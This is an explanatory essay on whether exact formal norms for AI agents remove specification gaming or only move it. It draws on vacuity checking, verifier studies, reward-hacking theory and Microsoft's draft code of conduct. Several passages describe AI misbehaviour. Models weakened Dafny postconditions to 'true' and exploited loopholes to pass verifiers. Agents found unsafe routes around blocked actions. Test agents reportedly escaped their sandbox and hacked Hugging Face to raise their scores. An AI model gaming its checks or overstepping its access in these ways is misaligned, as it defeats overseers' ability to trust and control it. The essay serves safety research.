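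Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, build two related checks into a tool that generates controllers for robots. Before synthesis, the tool gives the robot an impossible goal. The robot can then win only by making an assumption false, so if it has a winning strategy, the specification allows the robot to do this. After synthesis, another program searches the controller for deadlocks and for loops from which the robot can never reach its goal. The second check was necessary because, under one way of describing what happens when the robot retries a failed action, some controllers satisfied their formulas but could enter such a loop.

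A more radical solution is to restrict what counts as an assumption. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) defines the term so that an agent can never make an assumption false. Bloem and colleagues consider a similar condition rather strong, and it would be strong for the records agent, which could not rely on the backup server, a manager's inbox or anything else it can disrupt.

Assumptions can also fail for reasons the agent didn't cause. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes at a time. When a 100th plane arrives, the formula no longer requires anything, so the system can stop serving all the planes without violating it. Or suppose that a rule protects customer records only outside simulations, and testers tell the records agent that it is in a simulation. If a configuration mistake has connected the agent to the real database,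 it may delete real records because it treats the rule as inapplicable.

### Rules that are true for the wrong reason

The controller that grants nothing satisfies its formula vacuously, because the formula's condition never holds. Hardware engineers ran into this problem decades ago. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant named it "antecedent failure" in 1994. Other researchers then developed ways to detect it automatically. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that vacuity checking is now a standard step in commercial model checkers.

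A vacuity check tests whether each part of a formula makes a difference. The program replaces one part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the model checker again. If the system still passes, that part was irrelevant. Take N2:

G(d → (¬c U r))

Replacing r with "false" makes the duty to restore a record impossible to fulfil, so the formula becomes equivalent to G¬d. An agent that satisfies this stricter formula in every run complies with N2 only because it never deletes a record without approval. If the agent fails the stricter formula, the model checker returns a run in which the agent deleted a record without approval and then restored it in time. An engineer can inspect this run, called an interesting witness, to see whether the rule works as intended. *LASA* (2025), which applies these ideas to chip security, sets out the theorems behind the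 method. The method needs roughly one run of the model checker for each part of the formula.

A specification can also be checked before there is a system to test, as in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016). Such a check would have caught the mistake of joining N1 and N2 in one formula, because the result is equivalent to G¬d whether or not "false" replaces r. Before training an agent on the formula, the company would have learned that the duty to restore records has no effect.

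A vacuity check does not, however, show whether a rule is vacuous for a good reason, as N2 should be, or because the agent has stopped logging complaints. One genuine case is also enough to pass, so an agent that logs and answers a single complaint and ignores a thousand others satisfies the rule non-vacuously. Similarly, the check would expose the controller that never grants a request, but not one that cooperates in a single possible run and sabotages the assumption in all the others. Because the check uses the same labels as the formula, it also treats an agent that blanks records as one that deletes nothing.

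The method also needs a model of the system, which companies rarely have for an agent built on a language model. *Bounded Loops* notes that there is no equivalent of vacuity checking for the commands and test suites that decide whether such an agent has finished its work. A company can still test whether a rule's condition occurs in each trace, as *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* does. The company could then count how often each condition occurs and compare the result with an independent source. If customers sent 500 angry emails in a month when the agent logged three complaints, the company should investigate.

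### Acts that no rule mentions

When a company's norms neither forbid nor permit an act, the program supervising the agent needs a default. Temporal formulas allow the act by default. Whether a trace satisfies G¬d depends only on d, so the agent may do anything that leaves d false, including acts that no proposition describes. Restraining bolts have the same default because they penalize only acts that match a violation specification.

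Many side effects therefore go unpunished. The records agent might close requests faster by copying the customer table to an unsecured server, or by running searches so large that they slow down the company's website. The agent gains nothing by avoiding these effects, so it may cause them even if it has no interest in them.

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) found this kind of gap in their own monitor. It supervises a simulated agent that arranges medical evacuations, using rules about where aircraft and patient records may go, who has authorised each step, and what free-text notes contain. A second version supervises military supply convoys. In each setting, the monitor stopped all nine scripted attacks and blocked none of the nine legitimate runs. But in another experiment, three tools could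 put records in restricted places without triggering the location rule. In yet another, a forged authorisation satisfied a requirement that bound the agent. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules alone cannot provide complete enforcement, which also depends on the tools and on reliable evidence of who did what.

The opposite default blocks whatever the rules do not expressly permit, so it would have stopped the three tools until someone reviewed them. Scheutz and Little's shopping agent follows this default when it avoids anything its human demonstrators never did.

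Suppose the records agent can do 1,000 kinds of things that no rule mentions, and ten of them are harmful. If the monitor forbids them all, the agent must ask before doing any of the 990 harmless ones. Managers will notice the interruptions at once, and they may respond by granting broad permissions, such as permission to run any script, which would allow most of the harmful acts again. If the monitor permits them all, the agent may do harm often even though only 1% of its options are harmful, because it does not choose among them at random. If one of the ten is the fastest way to close requests, a well-trained agent may use it every day. Blocking the known violations may even push the agent towards the unlisted ones. In the customer-service study that Dantas and colleagues review, agents whose actions were blocked found other unsafe routes.

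A company could set different defaults for different unlisted acts, allowing those that are easy to undo, blocking those that are not, and referring doubtful cases to a person. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor similarly blocks all definite violations and lets the operator choose whether to block suspected ones or refer them to a person. The weak point is again a label, since someone must decide which acts are easy to undo. Copying the customer table to an unsecured server looks reversible because the agent can delete the copy, but it cannot delete copies that strangers have made.

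The best remedy for side effects may come from programming. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* lists frame conditions among the things a programmer can specify in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A frame condition states which data a procedure may change, and the verifier rejects the procedure if it could change anything else. The records agent's company could likewise list the tables that each type of request may alter and have the database refuse all other changes. This would protect the rest of the database without anyone having to foresee each way of damaging it, but it would not keep the website fast, because the restriction covers only changes to tables.

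### Programs that satisfy the verifier

Machine-checked programming removes most of the difficulties with labels and environments. A program's output is a definite value, and the verifier proves that it has the required property for every permitted input. In Dafny, the programmer states this property as a postcondition. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the postcondition should require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. The postcondition may still not express what the programmer wanted, and language models have often passed the verifier when the postcondition failed to do so.

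The crudest method is to change the postcondition. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that models sometimes replaced it with "true", which every program satisfies. Experimenters can prevent this by locking the specification, but it may still be weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* reports promising first training results in which, on closer analysis, the models were exploiting loopholes in the problems. Some programs met their contracts without solving the task. Blocking this behaviour led to results that better reflected the models' performance.

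Weak specifications also appear in the data for training and testing models. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in one dataset had conditions that were true whatever the program did. A language model judged five times whether to keep each task, and a majority vote left 67 tasks.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how little a high verification rate can mean. They rebuilt an existing system that uses a language model to write Dafny programs, ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, and examined what the verifier had proved.

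| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that passed the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of these, programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Of these, programs with a postcondition that refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For most of these programs, the verifier had proved properties such as termination, but nothing about whether the output was correct. The model left out postconditions because the example in its prompt had none. Vempaty and colleagues also point out that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, so the last row understates the number of useful proofs, but the middle row is harder to discount.

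They then tested their own system, which rejects any program whose postcondition does not refer to the specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs in one set of problems and 14.8% in another still failed hidden tests. In their example, a specification called MaxCorrect is supposed to define the largest number in a list but accepts any non-negative result. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes both the verifier and the extra check.

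Models that write specifications may also copy a program's mistakes into them. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement with an incorrect program. The models wrote a well-formed specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of these programs. Sometimes the verifier accepted the incorrect program because the specification was wrong too. In one set of tests, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 specifications that followed the faulty program and 12 that were merely too weak. A company that asked a model to infer its policy from the records agent's past behaviour could likewise turn existing violations into rules.

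The most practical remedy is to test a specification with behaviour that it ought to reject. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 writes specifications for Dafny programs, and the system adds tests that should fail. If the verifier accepts one, the model has to try again. These tests exposed a postcondition that allowed results below −1. The verifier had accepted it because the program itself was correct. *TLA+-Bench* (2026), which covers a language for describing concurrent systems, similarly separates meaningful specifications from trivial ones by measuring whether a specification still passes after someone introduces a deliberate fault.

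During training, the verifier's approval may also need a second check. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) audits each program the model submits and lets the audit override the verifier. It audits the program instead of the model's reasoning, on the grounds that punishing a model for visible cheating teaches it to hide it.

The records agent's company could test its norms in the same way, by collecting examples of conduct it would object to and checking that the formulas flag them. A run where the agent deletes twenty records and restores one would expose the flaw in N2. A run where it blanks a record would expose the flaw in the label for deletion, but only if the test starts from the database, because whoever wrote the test as a trace would already have decided whether the blanking counts as a d.

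## Whether exact norms remove gaming or move it

A company that tests its norms against examples of bad conduct can repair every flaw that the tests expose. According to the relocation thesis, its agent will then exploit something else. The argument for this has four premises:

- **Binding:** A formal norm restricts an agent only through its propositions, its conditions and a model of the world.
- **Gap:** These do not fully capture what the norm's author intended.
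- **Profit:** Some behaviour that the formula allows and the author would forbid is worth more to the agent than doing what the author intended.
- **Search:** A capable agent finds this behaviour.

If all four premises are true, the agent will game the norm, so the removal thesis is false. The relocation thesis, that exactness *only* moves the gaming, also requires the remaining loopholes to be about as profitable and as easy to find as the ones the exact norm closed. The best case for formal norms is that most of the premises are true but this further assumption is false.

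The binding premise is hard to dispute because no formula can distinguish two runs with the same labels, as Bacchiani pointed out. An agent may also avoid some act out of a habit it acquired in training, but the formula does not cause that restraint.

### Can a norm be complete?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic argument for the gap premise in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. The rule's author wanted a quiet park and never decided how much quiet to give up for children's games. Hart called this feature of rules open texture and traced it to our ignorance of future facts and the vagueness of our aims.

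Suppose the records agent replaces a customer's name with a code and gives the key to the legal department. If nobody at the company has considered whether the customer's information has then disappeared, there is no intention on this point for a formula to match or fail to match. The engineer who writes the labelling function still decides the question, perhaps without noticing.

Hart also described a world in which the gap premise would be false. It would have a finite number of features, and we would know all of them and how they could combine, so a rule-maker could settle every case in advance. Chess is like this, and so are some parts of the records agent's job. The norm "No two invoices have the same number" leaves little room for a gap because it is about the table itself, not what the table represents.

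Whether a norm is complete also depends on its purpose. ContrAgent, the system that checks tool calls against contracts, had a rule that no refund may exceed $42. If the company wants a person to handle each refund above that amount, the formula captures its intention. If it wants to limit how much each customer can get back, two $40 refunds to the same customer satisfy the formula but defeat that purpose.

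Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a misspecified reward to an incomplete contract, which does not state what the parties should do in every contingency. A complete contingent contract would be ideal, but attempts to write one produce complex and strange documents, as *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) recounts. Drafting takes time, nobody foresees everything, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that a complete contract would mention.

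Incomplete contracts still work fairly well between people because laws and customs outside the contract fill the gaps. If a clerk's contract forbids unapproved deletions, the clerk and any judge would understand that blanking a record is no better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI that can use these laws and customs to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do. This approach differs from lengthening the formula because it relies heavily on the agent's understanding.

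Economics also offers an explanation of how gaming can move. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong incentives on those tasks draw effort away from the others. A flat wage may then be better. If the company measures closed requests precisely and the quality of its records hardly at all, raising the reward for closing requests could make the records worse.

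### Does gaming have to pay?

The profit premise compares gaming with doing what the author intended, so a company can make it false without removing every loophole. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for closing a request. It loses nothing if it deletes the record openly, 1 point if it copies the record before deleting it, and 4 if it uses a third trick that takes a lot of computation. It loses 3 if it waits for approval, because of the delay.

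If the company blocks the open deletion and the copying, the third trick is worth 6 points and waiting is worth 7, so the agent waits. A loophole remains, but the agent has no reason to use it. If managers then get slower and the delay subtracts 5 points, the agent switches to the third trick, although nobody has changed the norms. Faster approvals might therefore prevent more gaming than adding another formula would.

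Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical treatment of when it is safe to optimise one reward, the proxy, in place of another, the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the expected total that policy π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected total under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that:

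J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have the other two cleaned.

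Here the robot simply cleans a room or does not, so it has only eight policies. Safe proxies almost vanish once an agent can also choose at random. Suppose the records agent can spend its day in three ways:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Hasty | 8 | 4 |
| Careful | 10 | 10 |

Both rewards put the first three policies in the same order. A fourth policy picks "careful" with 60% probability at the start of the day and "idle" otherwise, so it earns 6 on average under either reward. "Hasty" earns 8 under the proxy and 4 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks "hasty" above the fourth policy while the true reward ranks it below, which makes the rewards hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them rates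 all policies the same.

This is weaker evidence that exact norms move gaming rather than remove it than it may seem. "Careful" is the best policy under both rewards, so an agent that finished its training would behave well. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that hackable rewards do not guarantee hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding definition, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. Under that definition, the careful agent is not reward hacking if the base policy is the random one.

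Whether the theorem applies to norms depends on how the designer uses them. If each violation carries a penalty, the task reward and the penalties add up to another reward, so the theorem applies directly. (For norms that depend on the past, we can apply it to pairs of environment and automaton states.)

A constraint removes policies instead of scoring them, but the agent still maximises a task reward over the policies that remain, and the theorem applies to that reward. If the database refuses every unapproved deletion, the agent's other options form a smaller MDP, where it can still choose at random. The number of closed requests is still a hackable reward there, unless it ranks the remaining policies exactly as the company would. The same is true if the company allows one unapproved deletion per 10,000 requests.

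A constraint can still do a lot of good by removing the worst policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimise rewards must prevent reward hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or by controlling optimisation. A formal norm can limit the set precisely. They also prove that if the set is finite and its policies behave differently, every true reward has a useful unhackable proxy. A company that let its agent choose only from a list of vetted procedures, without randomly mixing them, could in principle find such a proxy. The results cover only finite MDPs and Markovian rewards.

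### Agents that do not maximise

The profit premise also assumes that the agent always takes the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives, instead picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions that some trusted source might take. If human clerks blank a record to close a request once in 10,000 cases, and the agent picks from the top 10% of what clerks do, it will blank a record in at most one case in 1,000, however highly blanking scores. A maximiser might do so every time. The drawback is that the quantilizer also makes little use of good methods that clerks rarely try.

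An agent that follows rules for their own sake can still be unsafe. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers an AI that does whatever its moral rules recommend unless this would violate a separate list of absolute prohibitions, such as "Never kill people". A ban on any risk of serious harm would leave the AI unable to act. If the designers instead permit acts whose probability of being safe exceeds some threshold, the prohibitions give the AI no reason to prefer a less harmful forbidden act to a more harmful one. It would need such a reason if it had to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction.

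A risk threshold for each act also does not limit the total risk. If the records agent may run any script with less than a 1% chance of losing a record, it can run 100 scripts with a 0.9% chance each. The chance of losing at least one record is then 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%.

Another of D'Alessandro's examples is the rule "ensure you don't kill innocent people", which could forbid each killing or require the agent to minimise its own killings over time. On the second reading, the agent may kill now to prevent itself from killing more people later. The records agent could face a smaller version of this choice if it expects a faulty update to make it delete 100 records tomorrow and can stop the update by deleting one configuration record today. A supervisor that blocks every unapproved deletion would prevent it from deleting that record, while a penalty for each deletion would give it a reason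 to go ahead. The English sentence "Ensure that you delete nothing without approval" can be read either way, but an engineer who formalises it has to choose one reading.

In an online discussion of these ideas, D'Alessandro agreed that powerful AI may be prone to unpredictable "rules-lawyering", but argued that how a rule-following agent acts depends on more than how the rules are stated. The profit premise may therefore fail for an agent that does not maximise outcomes, but exact wording alone does not make it fail.

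### What changes with capability

Suppose a set of prose norms has 100 profitable loopholes, and an agent has a 1% chance of finding each. Its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If exact norms leave only ten loopholes, the chance falls to about 10%. But an agent with a 50% chance of finding each has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Real loopholes are not equally hard to find, and finding one may help with the next. Still, having fewer loopholes helps less as agents improve, unless the company can repair them quickly or make them unprofitable.

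The change may also be sudden. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which optimisation first raised both the proxy and the true reward, but then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A company that tested its agent before the collapse would have concluded that the specification worked.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment through a flaw in a service for downloading approved software, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Never resist correction, shutdown'*. The agents guessed that another company, Hugging Face, was storing something relevant to the test, so they hacked into its systems and took information that raised their scores. The test relied on the assumption that the environment was isolated, and a weaker agent would probably never have shown that this assumption was false.

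Capability also helps with the gap premise, because a better language model can infer more of what a norm's author meant. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using cabin upgrades to get around an airline's ban on flight changes once the policy stated its aim. But it had understood the original policy well enough to plan around it. Better understanding makes it possible for an agent to follow a norm's purpose, but the agent must also be trained to do so.

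### The case for exact norms

A fair comparison also has to count the gaps in norms written in ordinary language. A program can check a million traces against a formula and apply the same standard to each, while a manager can read perhaps a few dozen. The labels and assumptions of a formal norm are also written down, so an engineer can test each one separately. A prose policy relies on just as many assumptions but seldom lists them.

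Formal norms can also reveal conflicts before deployment. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a planned test in which a model must stop a file transfer without reversing, on its own initiative, the steps it has already completed. Suppose the records agent's company adopts a broader rule that the agent must take no further action once a manager tells it to stop. If the agent deletes a record at noon and a manager stops it at one, restoring the record violates the new rule and leaving it deleted violates N2. An engineer who tried to build a shield for both rules would discover the conflict, because every position with a missing record would be unsafe. If the rules were written only in a prose handbook, the conflict might go unnoticed until it occurred.

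The most ambitious version of this case is guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out. Their systems would have three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

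For the records agent, the world model would cover the database, the backup server and the staff. The specification might require that the chance of losing a customer's information without anyone deciding to remove it stay below one in a million per day. The specification would be about the effect on the customer, so blanking a record would count as a loss, just as deleting it would.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to include every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more outcomes than could really happen. If nobody knows whether the backup server will respond, the model allows both possibilities and the proof must cover both. The agent then gains nothing by blocking the server, because the proof doesn't depend on the server working. But a model that allows for too many outcomes may leave the agent with no action that the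 verifier can approve.

The programme's founders list the gap between what designers specify and what they intend among the reasons to worry about advanced AI, and they concede that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise. They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over specifications, so that the guarantee does not depend on getting any single specification right. Their main argument is that testing alone is worse. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

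They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while today's failure rate is below 0.4% per decade, an improvement they credit to better theory. The comparison supports using models and calculations, but a capable agent, unlike a bridge, might search for mistakes in its engineer's calculations.

Critics object most strongly to the world model. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies to a model, not to the physical world, and that no one has models good enough to prove much about the most serious threats. This objection is much weaker for a database than for a human body or an economy. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the programme, has since pursued a looser design. In 2025 he founded the non-profit LawZero to develop a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own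 and would estimate the probability that another agent's action causes harm. A system could then block actions whose estimated probability of harm exceeds some threshold, but the guarantee would depend on those estimates and on what counts as harm.

Work on language-model agents up to 2026 suggests that the specification is now the weaker part. Vempaty and colleagues got a language model to write programs that nearly always passed a verifier, but most of the proofs established nothing about the output. Dantas and colleagues also identify specification as the bottleneck in their survey of 38 studies. Monitoring agents while they run is the most mature method of enforcement. It reduced unsafe actions by 65% in one study of household agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty,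 so this evidence is too weak to refute either thesis.

### A norm against gaming

A company could forbid its agent to use loopholes instead of closing them one by one. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. A model should fail a task if completing it would break a rule in the code, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that the model must consider any violation a failure, which addresses the worry that AI may go to dangerous lengths to finish a task.

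This part of the code is easy to formalise. Let v be "the agent violates a listed rule" and s be "the task counts as a success":

G(v → G¬s)

If the agent earns reward only for successes, no gain from the task can outweigh a detected violation. But if an honest failure and a detected violation both earn nothing, an agent with any chance of escaping detection does better by breaking the rule to succeed than by failing honestly. To remove that incentive when a success is worth 10 points and the company detects 90% of violations, the company must also subtract more than about 1.1 points for each violation it detects. Once the agent has violated one rule, it has already failed the task, so it also needs a norm requiring it to stop and report what happened.

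A ban on working *around* the rules is much harder to formalise. Let w be "the agent works around a rule". The formula G¬w is exact, but someone has to determine when w is true. If the company can express the purpose of N1 as a formula P, it can define w as true whenever the agent complies with the listed norms but makes P false. This amounts to adding P to the list, and the agent can exploit the labels in P. If the company cannot express the purpose as a formula, a person or a language model has to judge each case, and the agent can exploit the judge's mistakes.

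Microsoft's draft also names more concrete signs of a workaround. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that models must not escalate their access, bypass restrictions in their environment, hide traces of their actions from auditors or continue after their authorisation expires. A program could check for several of these violations in an access log. But the records agent that copied a record to delete the original would pass these checks if it already had permission to make copies.

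According to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, Microsoft had not yet trained its models on the draft code and asked the public where the language was "too loose to evaluate". Its planned evaluations divide 15 behaviours into smaller traits that testers can score, and InfoCom notes that Microsoft expects some of the behaviours to conflict. For example, a model could avoid working around any rule by failing every doubtful task, but that would conflict with the code's instruction to weigh the risk of harm against the drawbacks of refusing legitimate requests.

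Legislatures face a similar difficulty and sometimes begin a statute with a purpose clause, which states what the law is for and guides judges in unclear cases. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought judges need to consider purpose even when the words seem clear. In a 1958 debate with Hart, he asked whether a ban on vehicles in a park would forbid mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it would not disturb anyone.

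A company could give its agent's formulas a purpose clause and appoint a judge, human or machine, to apply it. The judge would be most useful alongside the formulas. Suppose the formulas miss 10% of harmful acts and the judge misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of harmful acts get past both, although an agent that looks for acts both will miss will get more through. The judge should be able to add prohibitions but not lift them. Otherwise the agent could ask the judge to waive N1 for an unapproved deletion by arguing that the deletion serves N1's purpose. Under this arrangement, Fuller's patriots would have to wait for a person with authority to make an exception.

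### How to tell whether gaming has moved

Few experiments so far can show whether exact norms reduce gaming or move it elsewhere, because many score agents by the same formulas they enforce. A better study would measure how often an agent defeats the purpose of its norms, using a standard that neither the agent nor its monitor uses.

The experimenters could build a simulated company and give the records agent 1,000 tasks under each of three conditions: norms in prose, the same norms as formulas with a monitor, and formulas with both a monitor and a judge. They would spend equal time drafting each version, so that any advantage of the formulas would not come merely from extra thought. They would decide in advance which outcomes the company would object to, and compare the whole database before and after each run. Reviewers who did not know which version of the norms the agent had received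 would decide unclear cases.

Every harmful run would count either as an open violation, which breaks the wording of a norm, or as gaming, which does not. With invented figures, the results for prose and formulas might look like this:

| Condition | Open violations | Gaming | Total harmful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Formulas, if all of it moves | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Formulas, if some of it moves | 5 | 40 | 45 |
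| Formulas, if none of it moves | 5 | 20 | 25 |

Criminologists face a similar problem, called displacement, when extra police on one street may have driven burglars to the next. We can define the displacement rate as the increase in gaming divided by the fall in open violations. It is 75 / 75 = 100% if all the harm moves and 20 / 75 ≈ 27% if some of it does. It would be negative if the formulas reduced gaming by closing loopholes that the prose had left open. In the case where some of the harm moves, open violations fall by 94% and gaming doubles, so a study that counted only one of them would miss that the total number of harmful runs fell by 55%.

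The experimenters would also have to report how many tasks the agent completed as the company intended, since an agent could avoid causing harm by refusing every task. They could estimate how much gaming the reviewers miss by planting a few loopholes of each kind (a faulty label, an exception that the agent can trigger, an assumption it can sabotage, a harmful act that no rule mentions) and recording each use automatically. If the reviewers caught 30 of 40 uses, the true amount of gaming would probably be about a third higher than the reviewers' count.

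Finally, the study should run for several rounds and include agents of different abilities. After each round, the experimenters would repair the loopholes and retrain the agents under the new norms. If the removal thesis is right, the total number of harmful runs should approach zero. If the relocation thesis is right, the total should stay near its original level, with different loopholes in each round. It might instead fall for weaker agents and stay at 100 for the strongest. The exact norms would then have raised the skill an agent needs to game them, and the company would have to repeat the study with every new model.
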